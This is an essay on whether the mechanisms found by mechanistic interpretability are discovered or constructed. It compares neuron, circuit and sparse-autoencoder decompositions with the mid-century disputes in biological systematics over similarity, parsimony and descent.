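# Are the mechanisms found in neural networks discovered or constructed?

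## Taking a network apart, and the biologists' dispute over classification

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by examining their internal computation. The people who build a network write its training procedure, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and in most cases they do not know what it is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of recovering that procedure into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposals. A division into parts with roles is called a decomposition. A mechanism is a part, or an organised set of parts, that is said to produce some of the network's behaviour.

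A neural network of any size can be divided into parts in many ways, so a method for dividing it needs a rule for preferring some divisions to others, usually one that favours simplicity. The resulting parts may therefore reflect the rule rather than the organisation of the network. Biologists had a similar dispute from the 1950s to the 1980s. Specialists in systematics, which classifies organisms and reconstructs their relationships, argued over whether their groups existed in nature or were products of their methods. They also argued over what justified preferring the simplest arrangement.

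### What is inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function assembled from simple units, its neurons, which sit in layers. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve, for example one that turns every negative total into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, a constant b and a curve σ:

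activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are good. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A layer of d neurons produces a list of d activations, which can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the neurons' activations.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. Attention modules carry information from one token's position to another's. Blocks of neurons called MLPs, short for multi-layer perceptrons, transform the information at each position. Both add their results to the stream, so that after ℓ layers it holds the token's starting values h₀ plus everything the modules have written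 since:

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

This sum is already a decomposition into pieces of architecture, and it would be convenient if each piece had one function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron of this kind, which responds strongly to the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter turns it up or down. Many neurons instead respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader, a property called polysemanticity, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads.

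So researchers look for parts that cut across the architecture, which they call "features". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the neuron or direction that carries the information, from its content, the thing in the world that the vehicle stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability papers use "feature" for both. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, which is the vehicle. When the question is whether the units a tool finds match anything the network represents, it is safer to keep "feature" for the represented property and to call the tool's output a "latent" or "component" until someone has shown the match.

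A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that, on some researcher's account, carries out a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, hoping that what remained would be easy to untangle. They gave the models simple tasks with two possible completions and pruned away whatever each task did not need. Each edge in the resulting circuits is a single nonzero weight. One circuit closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a quote-detecting neuron from this circuit and labels its input weights one at a time, with descriptions such as "inside double-quoted span". Most of these weights have interpretability scores at or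 near 1, though one scores zero.

Researchers test such claims by ablation, in which they remove a part or overwrite its activation, then run the network again to see what changes. A related method replaces one part's activity with another's. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They claimed that units for "Dallas" activate units for "Texas", which combine with units for "capital" to give "Austin". When they replaced the activity of the "Texas" units with that of "California" units, the model answered "Sacramento".

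That is good evidence for an intermediate step at which the state matters, but it doesn't show how many parts that step has. "Texas" might be one unit, or a dozen that together cover the place, its laws and its football teams, and a different tool might well return the dozen.

### Whether the parts depend on the rule

A simplicity criterion is the rule a method uses to choose between decompositions. The rule may be to choose the one with the fewest parts active at any one time, or the one with the shortest description overall. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make the rule explicit in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, scoring an explanation on its faithfulness to the model's behaviour and on its complexity. They present several prominent methods as ways of restructuring a model into simpler parts without altering its function. They also derive a condition under which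 compression guarantees explanations that are more concise and closer to human ones. This guarantee does not establish that the network itself has the divisions those explanations describe.

*Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* gives a toy example in which the number of parts in a network can depend on the rule for dividing it. A network must tell apart red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. One layer works out colour and shape, and the next uses them to pick a name. The researchers have twenty images to study. If they want as few parts as possible, the first layer has two, redness and cubeness. If they want as few parts as possible active at once, it has four, since each image then needs only the part for its own kind of object. They could also defend a count of twenty, with one part per image, which reproduces the data perfectly.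 The essay suggests that a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, could go from two parts to four to twenty as its user enlarges the dictionary.

Whether the same parts would appear under a different simplicity criterion is a separate question from whether some fact about the network makes one set of parts correct. In the toy case the parts would change, and for a real network anyone can find out by changing the criterion and running the method again. Rerunning methods does not settle the second question, because several criteria might agree only through a shared bias, and where they disagree, one of them may be a bad guide. The toy network does give some reason to favour the answer "two". If it is shown a red pyramid, the two-part description predicts that the redness part will respond as usual, while the four-part description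 predicts nothing in particular. The essay argues more generally that an explanation in terms of features a network does not use will probably generalise differently from the network.

Realism about networks is the view that a correct decomposition describes structure that exists regardless of the criterion used to find it. Conventionalism is the view that our criteria and purposes, not the network, determine the choice among adequate decompositions. Realists and conventionalists both consider a description inadequate if it gets the network's behaviour wrong.

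Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, traces the realist attitude to classification to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, nineteenth-century philosophers who thought that scientific taxonomy aims to discover kinds. This attitude is roughly the default in interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field is guided by the belief that networks have a human-understandable mechanistic description waiting to be uncovered, though a footnote adds that the field has no shared formal definition of such a description. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this attitude scientific realism, a search for the one true explanatory algorithm, and sides against it, treating explanations as models that people build for prediction and control.

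Williams and colleagues also object to what they call the "One True Decomposition". Life scientists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and a network may likewise contain mechanisms nested within mechanisms. This objection undermines the idea that only one level counts, but it is weaker against realism itself, because a realist can accept that organs and cells both exist whatever anyone's purposes are. It would be harder for a realist to account for two incompatible divisions of the same layer, at the same level, that explain its behaviour equally well.

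### Useful, causally accurate, unique

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that a decomposition is useful, that it is causally accurate, and that it is unique. It is useful if it helps someone do something, such as predict a failure or monitor a system. It is causally accurate if intervening on its parts has the effects the description predicts. It is unique, or "identifiable" in technical terms, if no other decomposition meets the same criteria equally well.

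The toy network shows how a decomposition can be useful without being the one the network computes with. If the network's internals behave alike within each of the four kinds of object and differently between kinds, a tester can check four cases instead of every possible image, even though the layer computes with two variables. It is also easy to give a description that is causally accurate but not useful. A complete list of the weights is enough to predict the effect of every intervention, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people have this complete knowledge of every network they study and still do not understand the networks.

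Uniqueness is the claim that evidence most often fails to establish. Researchers have found a direction in the activations of some language models that can be used to make the models more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues accept that result, but warn that it does not show the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. A successful intervention supports claims about the part it changed. To support a claim of uniqueness, researchers must search seriously for alternatives and find none, or prove that none exist.

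The same survey describes a case in which rival explanations did appear. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues used representation theory, a branch of algebra, to explain how small networks learn group operations (a family of abstract arithmetic-like rules). Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one that incorporated both. A realist will see researchers getting closer to the real mechanism. A conventionalist can answer that the preference for a broader account is another criterion that the researchers supplied. The episode alone does not settle this disagreement, but it shows that careful reverse engineering can produce an incomplete account.

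### Three schools of classification

For most of its history, systematics relied on expert judgment. The evolutionary taxonomists, most prominently Ernst Mayr, considered both the descent of organisms and how different they had become. *Phylogenetic Inference* (Haber 2008) describes the revolt against them. The numerical taxonomists, or pheneticists, complained that taxonomy was more an art than a science. Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath, who set out the programme in a 1963 book, wanted a procedure that anyone with the same data could repeat. They would score organisms on many traits, compute an overall similarity for each pair, and cluster the most similar. They did not think that anyone could validly infer evolutionary relationships, and they left descent out. The cladists, who followed the German entomologist Willi Hennig and gained strength around 1970, based classification on descent.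 For them, a proper group contains an ancestor, all of its descendants and nothing else, however different the members look.

Crocodiles look more like lizards than birds, since crocodiles and lizards are both scaly, cold-blooded quadrupeds, while birds have feathers and wings. But crocodiles share a more recent common ancestor with birds than with lizards. Cladists therefore group crocodiles with birds, and deny that "reptile" in the everyday sense, which excludes birds, names a proper group. Mayr agreed that classification had to rest on genealogy, but according to *Two kinds of natural classification and hybrid classifications*, he still insisted that crocodilians were more closely allied to reptiles than to birds.

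Mayr and a cladist could thus draw different groups on the same family tree. They disagreed about what a group should represent, so new fossils would not have settled the dispute.

Haber stresses that the pheneticists' demand for objectivity did not commit them to realism. A procedure can give everyone who runs it the same groups without showing that those groups exist outside the procedure. Likewise, if two laboratories run a decomposition tool with the same settings and get the same parts, the result is repeatable, but the settings may still have produced it. The cladists accepted the demand for repeatable methods but held that similarity is meaningless until one has a theory of which similarities matter. They largely won the argument over the aim of systematics. Systematists now generally agree that they can infer descent, though they still disagree about how to do it.

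In the biologists' dispute, a character is a trait, such as feathers or one position in a DNA sequence, that biologists compare across organisms. A tree is a branching diagram of the order in which lineages split. Homology is likeness inherited from a common ancestor. Homoplasy is likeness that arose independently, as in the wings of birds and bats, or by reversal to an earlier state. Parsimony means preferring the tree that requires the fewest character changes. Velasco (2013), in *Philosophy and Phylogenetics*, uses a small worked example to show that parsimony can group species differently than overall similarity does.

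### How far the comparison goes

Interpretability resembles systematics in how it chooses among accounts that fit the same data. A biologist chooses among the many trees that fit a table of characters, and an interpretability researcher chooses among the many decompositions that fit a record of activations or weights. Both use a rule of simplicity, and the result depends on what they count. Haber notes that defenders of parsimony count evolutionary changes, but trees could be ranked by other features, so simplicity "is itself a claim in need of justification". An interpretability researcher can count active parts, all parts, or the length of the whole description, and the answer for the network with the eggs and cubes depended on which of these was counted.

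The comparison is limited mainly because artificial networks have no obvious counterpart to the evolutionary history of organisms. Haber distinguishes the true tree, which is the actual lineage, from the phylogenetic tree, which is a biologist's hypothesis about it. The hypothesis is right or wrong even if nobody can ever check it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) observes that artificial networks, unlike organisms, conventionally lack true inheritance mechanisms and developmental constraints. One model can start from a copy of another's weights, but two latents in the same dictionary do not descend from a common ancestor. An interpreter who claims that a decomposition is correct therefore needs some fact other than ancestry that would make it correct.

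Interpreters of networks also have better access to what they study than systematists do. Nobody can observe a phylogeny directly, and the fossil record is patchy. Anyone who holds a network's weights can read and change every one of them, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) singles out as an important difference from work on brains. This access makes ties harder for a realist to explain away. A systematist with two equally good trees can suppose that a lost fossil would have decided between them. An interpreter with two equally good decompositions already has all the weights and can appeal only to experiments that nobody has run yet. But a large network allows far more interventions than anyone could try, so a tie today may not last.

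## Choosing the parts: why similarity alone does not fix a grouping

Numerical taxonomy, the programme that Sokal and Sneath set out, starts with a table. Each row is an organism or a species, and each column is a character, such as fur length or the presence of a tail. The taxonomist fills in as many columns as possible and gives every character the same weight, because any reason for weighting some more heavily would probably come from a guess about how the organisms evolved. The taxonomist then computes a similarity score for each pair of rows. A clustering rule joins the two most similar rows, treats them as one, and repeats until all the rows are joined in a single branching diagram. To get groups, the taxonomist cuts the diagram at some level of similarity.

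According to Haber, all this rests on the assumption that choosing characters is a purely empirical job in which theory should play no part. The pheneticists resisted sorting characters into informative and uninformative ones, and expected that adding more characters would improve the measure of overall similarity.

But there are many ways to compute overall similarity, and the choice can decide the groups. Suppose a taxonomist scores three organisms on ten traits. Organism A has only trait 1, B has none, and C has traits 1, 2 and 3. The simple matching coefficient is the share of all ten traits on which two organisms agree, whether both have the trait or both lack it. The Jaccard coefficient leaves out the traits that both lack, so it is the number of traits both have divided by the number that at least one has.

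| Pair | Simple matching | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9/10 | 0 |
| A and C | 8/10 | 1/3 |
| B and C | 7/10 | 0 |

The clustering rule joins A to B first under simple matching, but A to C under the Jaccard coefficient. One reason to ignore shared absences, as Jaccard does, is that a snail and an oak are not alike just because neither has feathers. But apes have no tail, unlike most monkeys, and a taxonomist who ignores shared absences will miss that similarity among apes unless the table has a column for taillessness.

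The scores also depend on how the columns are worded. If the taxonomist records the absence of each trait instead of its presence, the Jaccard score becomes 9/10 for A and B and 7/9 for A and C, so A is now nearer to B. More data may not help either. If the taxonomist adds ninety traits that none of the three organisms has, A is still nearer to B under simple matching, by 99/100 to 98/100, and the Jaccard scores in the table do not change.

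### Similar in what respect?

Similarity does not fix a grouping even if we count every property, because any two things then come out equally similar. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this result, called the "ugly duckling" theorem, in the 1960s. Suppose there are two swans and a duckling, and we count predicates true of the same birds as one predicate. There are then eight predicates: one true of none of the birds, three true of a single bird, three true of exactly two, and one true of all three. The swans share two predicates, the one true of only the two of them and the one true of all three birds. The duckling and either swan also share exactly two. With n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

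Some of these predicates, such as "is the duckling or the second swan", look artificial, but excluding them for that reason requires the kind of judgment that equal weighting was meant to avoid. Banning compound predicates would not restore neutrality either, because which predicates look compound depends on the starting vocabulary. Suppose someone starts with "white" and "large", and defines "matched" as "both white and large, or neither". Someone else could start with "large" and "matched", and define "white" as "both large and matched, or neither". The theorem allows a realist to say that some properties are more natural than others and that swans share more of the natural ones, but not to derive that ranking from the number of shared properties.

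The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point without the mathematics in a 1972 essay. Calling two things similar means very little until you say in what respect. At an airport check-in, a bystander might compare suitcases by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner.

David Hull, a philosopher of biology, attacked the idea of a theory-free starting point in 1970. To enter a fin and an arm in the same column, a biologist must first decide that they are the same character in two animals, which requires some theory of how bodies correspond. Richard Richards argued in 2003 that systematists still lack a neutral rule for deciding where one character ends and the next begins. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are the same character by function but different characters by description, since one is skin and the other is feathers. By development they are both forelimbs, and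 so is a human arm. Equal weighting also depends on this choice, because a biologist who enters a wing as ten characters, for its bones, joints and feathers, gives it ten times the weight it would have as one.

The numerical taxonomists could fairly reply that their method was at least repeatable. Haber explains that they did not use "objective" to mean free of theory. Repeatability makes disagreements easier to locate, even though it does not determine which similarity coefficient to use. Two taxonomists with different groups can discover that one used simple matching and the other Jaccard, whereas two experts who rely on a trained eye may only be able to restate their judgments.

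Cladists use descent to decide which similarities count, and so they group crocodiles with birds. They use only derived traits, which arose within the group under study, and set aside traits that its members kept from older ancestors. Biologists also came to use descent to compare organs. As Haber recounts, the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue in 1843 as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". With evolutionary theory, biologists could later use common ancestry both to say when two organs are the same and to explain why.

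### Which parts the architecture picks out

Interpretability researchers have to choose their units before they can group them, whereas Sokal and Sneath started with organisms that were already separate. The units in a network could be neurons, attention heads, or directions in activation space, and some researchers use latents from a learned dictionary or components of the weights. DeepMind's *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* likewise calls a dictionary entry a latent, and reserves the word "feature" for the network and its inputs.

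The architecture gives some of these units a better claim than others. Consider the residual stream, the running list of numbers x that every module reads from and writes to. A module reads x by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Suppose a researcher rotates the whole space with a matrix R, and makes up for it by changing the weights to WR⁻¹:

(WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx

The module receives the same values as before. If the researcher also rotates everything the modules write, the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input, even though the numbers in its stream are different. This also holds for models such as Llama, which rescale the stream at each step, because the rescaling depends on the overall size of x, which rotation doesn't change, and the researcher can fold its extra weights into W. The axes of the residual stream are therefore an arbitrary choice of coordinates,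 so a single number in it, such as the 300th, is not a natural part of the network.

The neurons inside an MLP are different, because each one passes its total through the curve σ separately. Suppose two neurons have totals (1, −1), and the curve turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is (1, 0). If someone first rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the totals become (√2, 0), the curve changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So we can renumber the neurons without changing the function, but we can't freely rotate their axes. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, take the term to mean that the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes, by applying operations that a rotation would disturb. The architecture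 also partly singles out attention heads, since each one computes a separate attention pattern.

This makes a neuron a real unit of the computation, but each neuron need not stand for one thing. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such evidence moved researchers from neurons towards directions in activation space, according to *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025). A common explanation for these mixed responses is that the network represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives several alternatives, the simplest being that the features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons' axes. If two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons,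 each neuron responds to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons.

The match between neurons and concepts also depends on training. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but making the weights sparser makes the model somewhat less capable.

### The case for neurons

In 2026, researchers at Transluce, a research organisation, and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that neurons in ordinary models are better units than the field had thought.

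Arora and colleagues, the Transluce group, worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on subject–verb agreement: the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They scored each neuron for its influence on the choice of verb, kept the highest scorers as a circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. If m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, then

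faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A circuit that does all the work scores 1. On the same scale, the rest of the model without the circuit should score 0. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both counts, which matched circuits built from the latents of sparse autoencoders.

Neurons had looked much worse than latents in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices of method. The first was to use the MLP's output, in which a further matrix has mixed the neurons' activations into the coordinates of the residual stream. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about a hundred times larger, and they hypothesize that this is because the outputs have no privileged axes. The second was the formula for scoring influence, and changing it closed the remaining gap. So the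 ranking of neurons against latents depended on the measure, much as the grouping of A with B or C did.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment of Lindsey and colleagues, using Llama's neurons in place of the units learned from Claude. Their method found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six clusters, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas cluster, the model named the capitals of other states. The "state" cluster was the only one whose suppression didn't change the model's top answer. The clusters match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues reported for a different model, but the people who chose the 23 neurons already knew those categories, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between two blind searches would be.

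Arora and colleagues say that the field needs a principled way to cluster neurons. The Goodfire study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), proposes one, and the first half of its method looks much like numerical taxonomy. The researchers ran Llama on ten million prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated influence on the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and a clustering algorithm divided the resulting graph into "communities". A resolution setting controls how fine the communities are. No single value suited every mechanism, so they used six and pooled the results.

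Sokal and Sneath would have stopped there, but Shilov and colleagues also tested the communities by ablation on new prompts. They measured the effect as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For a given prompt and set of layers, a community passed if removing it raised the divergence to at least 0.7, and if keeping it while switching off almost every other MLP neuron in those layers left the divergence at 0.2 or less. They also checked that switching off those layers without keeping the community substantially changed the model's predictions.

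One community consists of six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. Keeping the six and four others that matter for a large share of all prompts, while turning off the remaining neurons in those layers (about 86,000), gave only 0.053.

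That is strong evidence about one narrow behaviour. Across the held-out prompts, the communities accounted for at least one layer's contribution in 10.3% of cases, against 3% for a random baseline, and no single resolution setting exceeded 5.7%. Shilov and colleagues found that the communities also varied with the data used to build the graph. About three-fifths of the communities they classified handle common phrases or suppress particular words, and fewer than 4% do retrieval or computation. The algorithm also puts each neuron in only one community at any one resolution, and they point out that this need not reflect how the model is organised.

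Goodfire researchers have also questioned how mixed neurons are. Shilov and colleagues were motivated by Nick Cammarata's 2026 proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. They also cite work by Curt Tigges and colleagues on a Qwen model, in which short descriptions of neurons predicted when the neurons would respond strongly. If Cammarata is right, some of the evidence that led researchers away from neurons came from people failing to see what a neuron's inputs had in common.

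### Causal role as the reason for a grouping

Cladists used descent to decide which likenesses to count, and interpretability researchers want to use causal role in the same way. On this view, neurons belong together because of what happens when someone removes or keeps them, and activating on the same prompts is only a clue that they do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

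However, causal role is a less definite standard than descent. Organisms have one history regardless of what researchers want to know, but the causal role of a group of neurons depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures, how large a change counts, and what replaces the neurons' normal activity. Shilov and colleagues set the activity to zero, while Arora and colleagues replaced it with the average. Joshi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions from a successful ablation to the prompts tested and the kind of ablation used.

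The "an" community shows how much choice this leaves. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of its six neurons, with the other MLP neurons in the same six layers switched off except for the four widely used ones. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, so no single one was necessary. One pair did nearly as well as all six, with a mean divergence of 0.07 against 0.06. Even without the strongest neuron, one pair kept the divergence to about 0.2. The experiment gives a good reason to group the six neurons together, but there is nearly as good a reason to treat a smaller group as the part.

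## Sparse dictionaries and what the simplicity penalty adds

Neurons are already part of a network, but researchers have to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the first one's recorded activations to get SAE latents. The latents therefore depend on what that training rewards.

The second network has two halves. The encoder takes the n activations x at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after layer 8, and turns them into m numbers, one for each latent. The decoder tries to rebuild x from those numbers:

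f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The curve σ turns negative totals into zero, so each latent is either off or on by some positive amount. Each latent also has a direction, which is its column of W_dec. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to how strongly it is on. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and m is usually much larger than n. Training adjusts both halves to make a loss small:

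loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, S grows as more latents switch on (S is often the sum of their activations), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A popular variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k most active latents for each input and sets the others to zero.

The sparsity term largely determines which dictionary training selects. Without it, a dictionary with two latents per dimension could reconstruct x perfectly, using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. The same construction works after any rotation of the axes, so many different dictionaries would have zero reconstruction error. The penalty favours those in which a typical input needs few active latents. This is sensible if the model represents many features and few are present at once, but that is an assumption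 of the loss, which training does not test. Sharkey and colleagues warn that sparsity is an imperfect proxy for interpretability. Maximising sparsity gives one latent per data point, like the count of twenty for the eggs and cubes.

The researcher sets the dictionary size m, the sparsity level (through λ or k) and the random seed, which fixes the initial weights. The researcher also chooses the form of σ and the text the model runs on. All of these choices affect the latents.

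### Changing the size

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found a latent that responded to text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. The researchers called this feature splitting. Splitting alone would make a larger dictionary a finer version of a smaller one.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They "stitched" latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. To predict which latents would help, they used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. Latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7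 (an angle of more than about 45 degrees) tended to reduce the error, because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding latents above the threshold tended to increase the error, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice, so these latents had to replace their counterparts instead.

The 1,536-latent dictionary, for example, has a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the 768-latent dictionary has nothing similar. Where that latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger dictionary's error.

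Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several in a smaller one, which suggests that the larger dictionaries had combined latents as well as split them. The penalty favours such compounds, just as counting active parts favoured four parts over two for the eggs and cubes. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each pairing, needs only one.

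Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It decomposed the Einstein latent into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

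The stitching result is the stronger of the two, because it shows directly that the small dictionaries miss something. The meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the directions they are meant to rebuild. They also come from a tool with its own sparsity constraint, which would return parts whether or not Einstein is a compound in GPT-2. But they resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2's activations rather than on another dictionary.

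### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. A matching algorithm paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Of 32,768 latents, 42% were shared. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

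Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest latent in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words. So a clear description of a latent is not evidence that it would appear in another run.

Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or a larger k, and rose with longer training. They attribute the differences between runs to the loss having many local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. This complicates the argument against realism, because two runs may stop at minima of unequal quality, in which case the loss could still have a single best dictionary that training rarely reaches.

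Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. This is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's, because it ignores the encoder. In the main setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The results varied with the type of SAE and the sparsity level:

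| Type of SAE | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most repeatable type gives the worst reconstruction, so a researcher can't simply choose the method whose runs agree best. Longer training doesn't remove the unstable latents either, since their share levels off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

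The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They tend to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, and removing them barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions. This held even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Unstable latents from different runs point in different directions, but each run's set spans much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space.

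Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen using synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lie in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

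Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE's latents would recur in another SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from Google's Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the two dictionaries converge as the data grow. The proof has to assume identifiability, meaning here that all the best dictionaries contain the same latents, and more data cannot make that assumption true.

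*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding any "true" features, since runs that disagree cannot all have found them. But runs can also agree because they share a seed or starting weights. "Archetypal" SAEs were one proposed fix for instability, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their extra stability to starting every run from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, and they suspect that this helped another group find matches between layers.

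### Counting bits instead of latents

Sparsity is a crude measure of simplicity, because it charges for active latents and nothing for the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length instead. Imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who already has the decoder. For each active latent, you must say which one it is and how strongly it is on. With L active latents out of D, and B bits for each strength, the message takes at most about

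L × (B + log₂ D) bits

For a typical GPT-2 dictionary, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits each, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens is the other extreme. Only one latent is active at a time, but identifying it takes about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 for this case, apparently because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds, but the ordinary dictionary gives the shortest description with either figure. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because its reconstruction loses some information while the other two are exact.

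On images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small spots.

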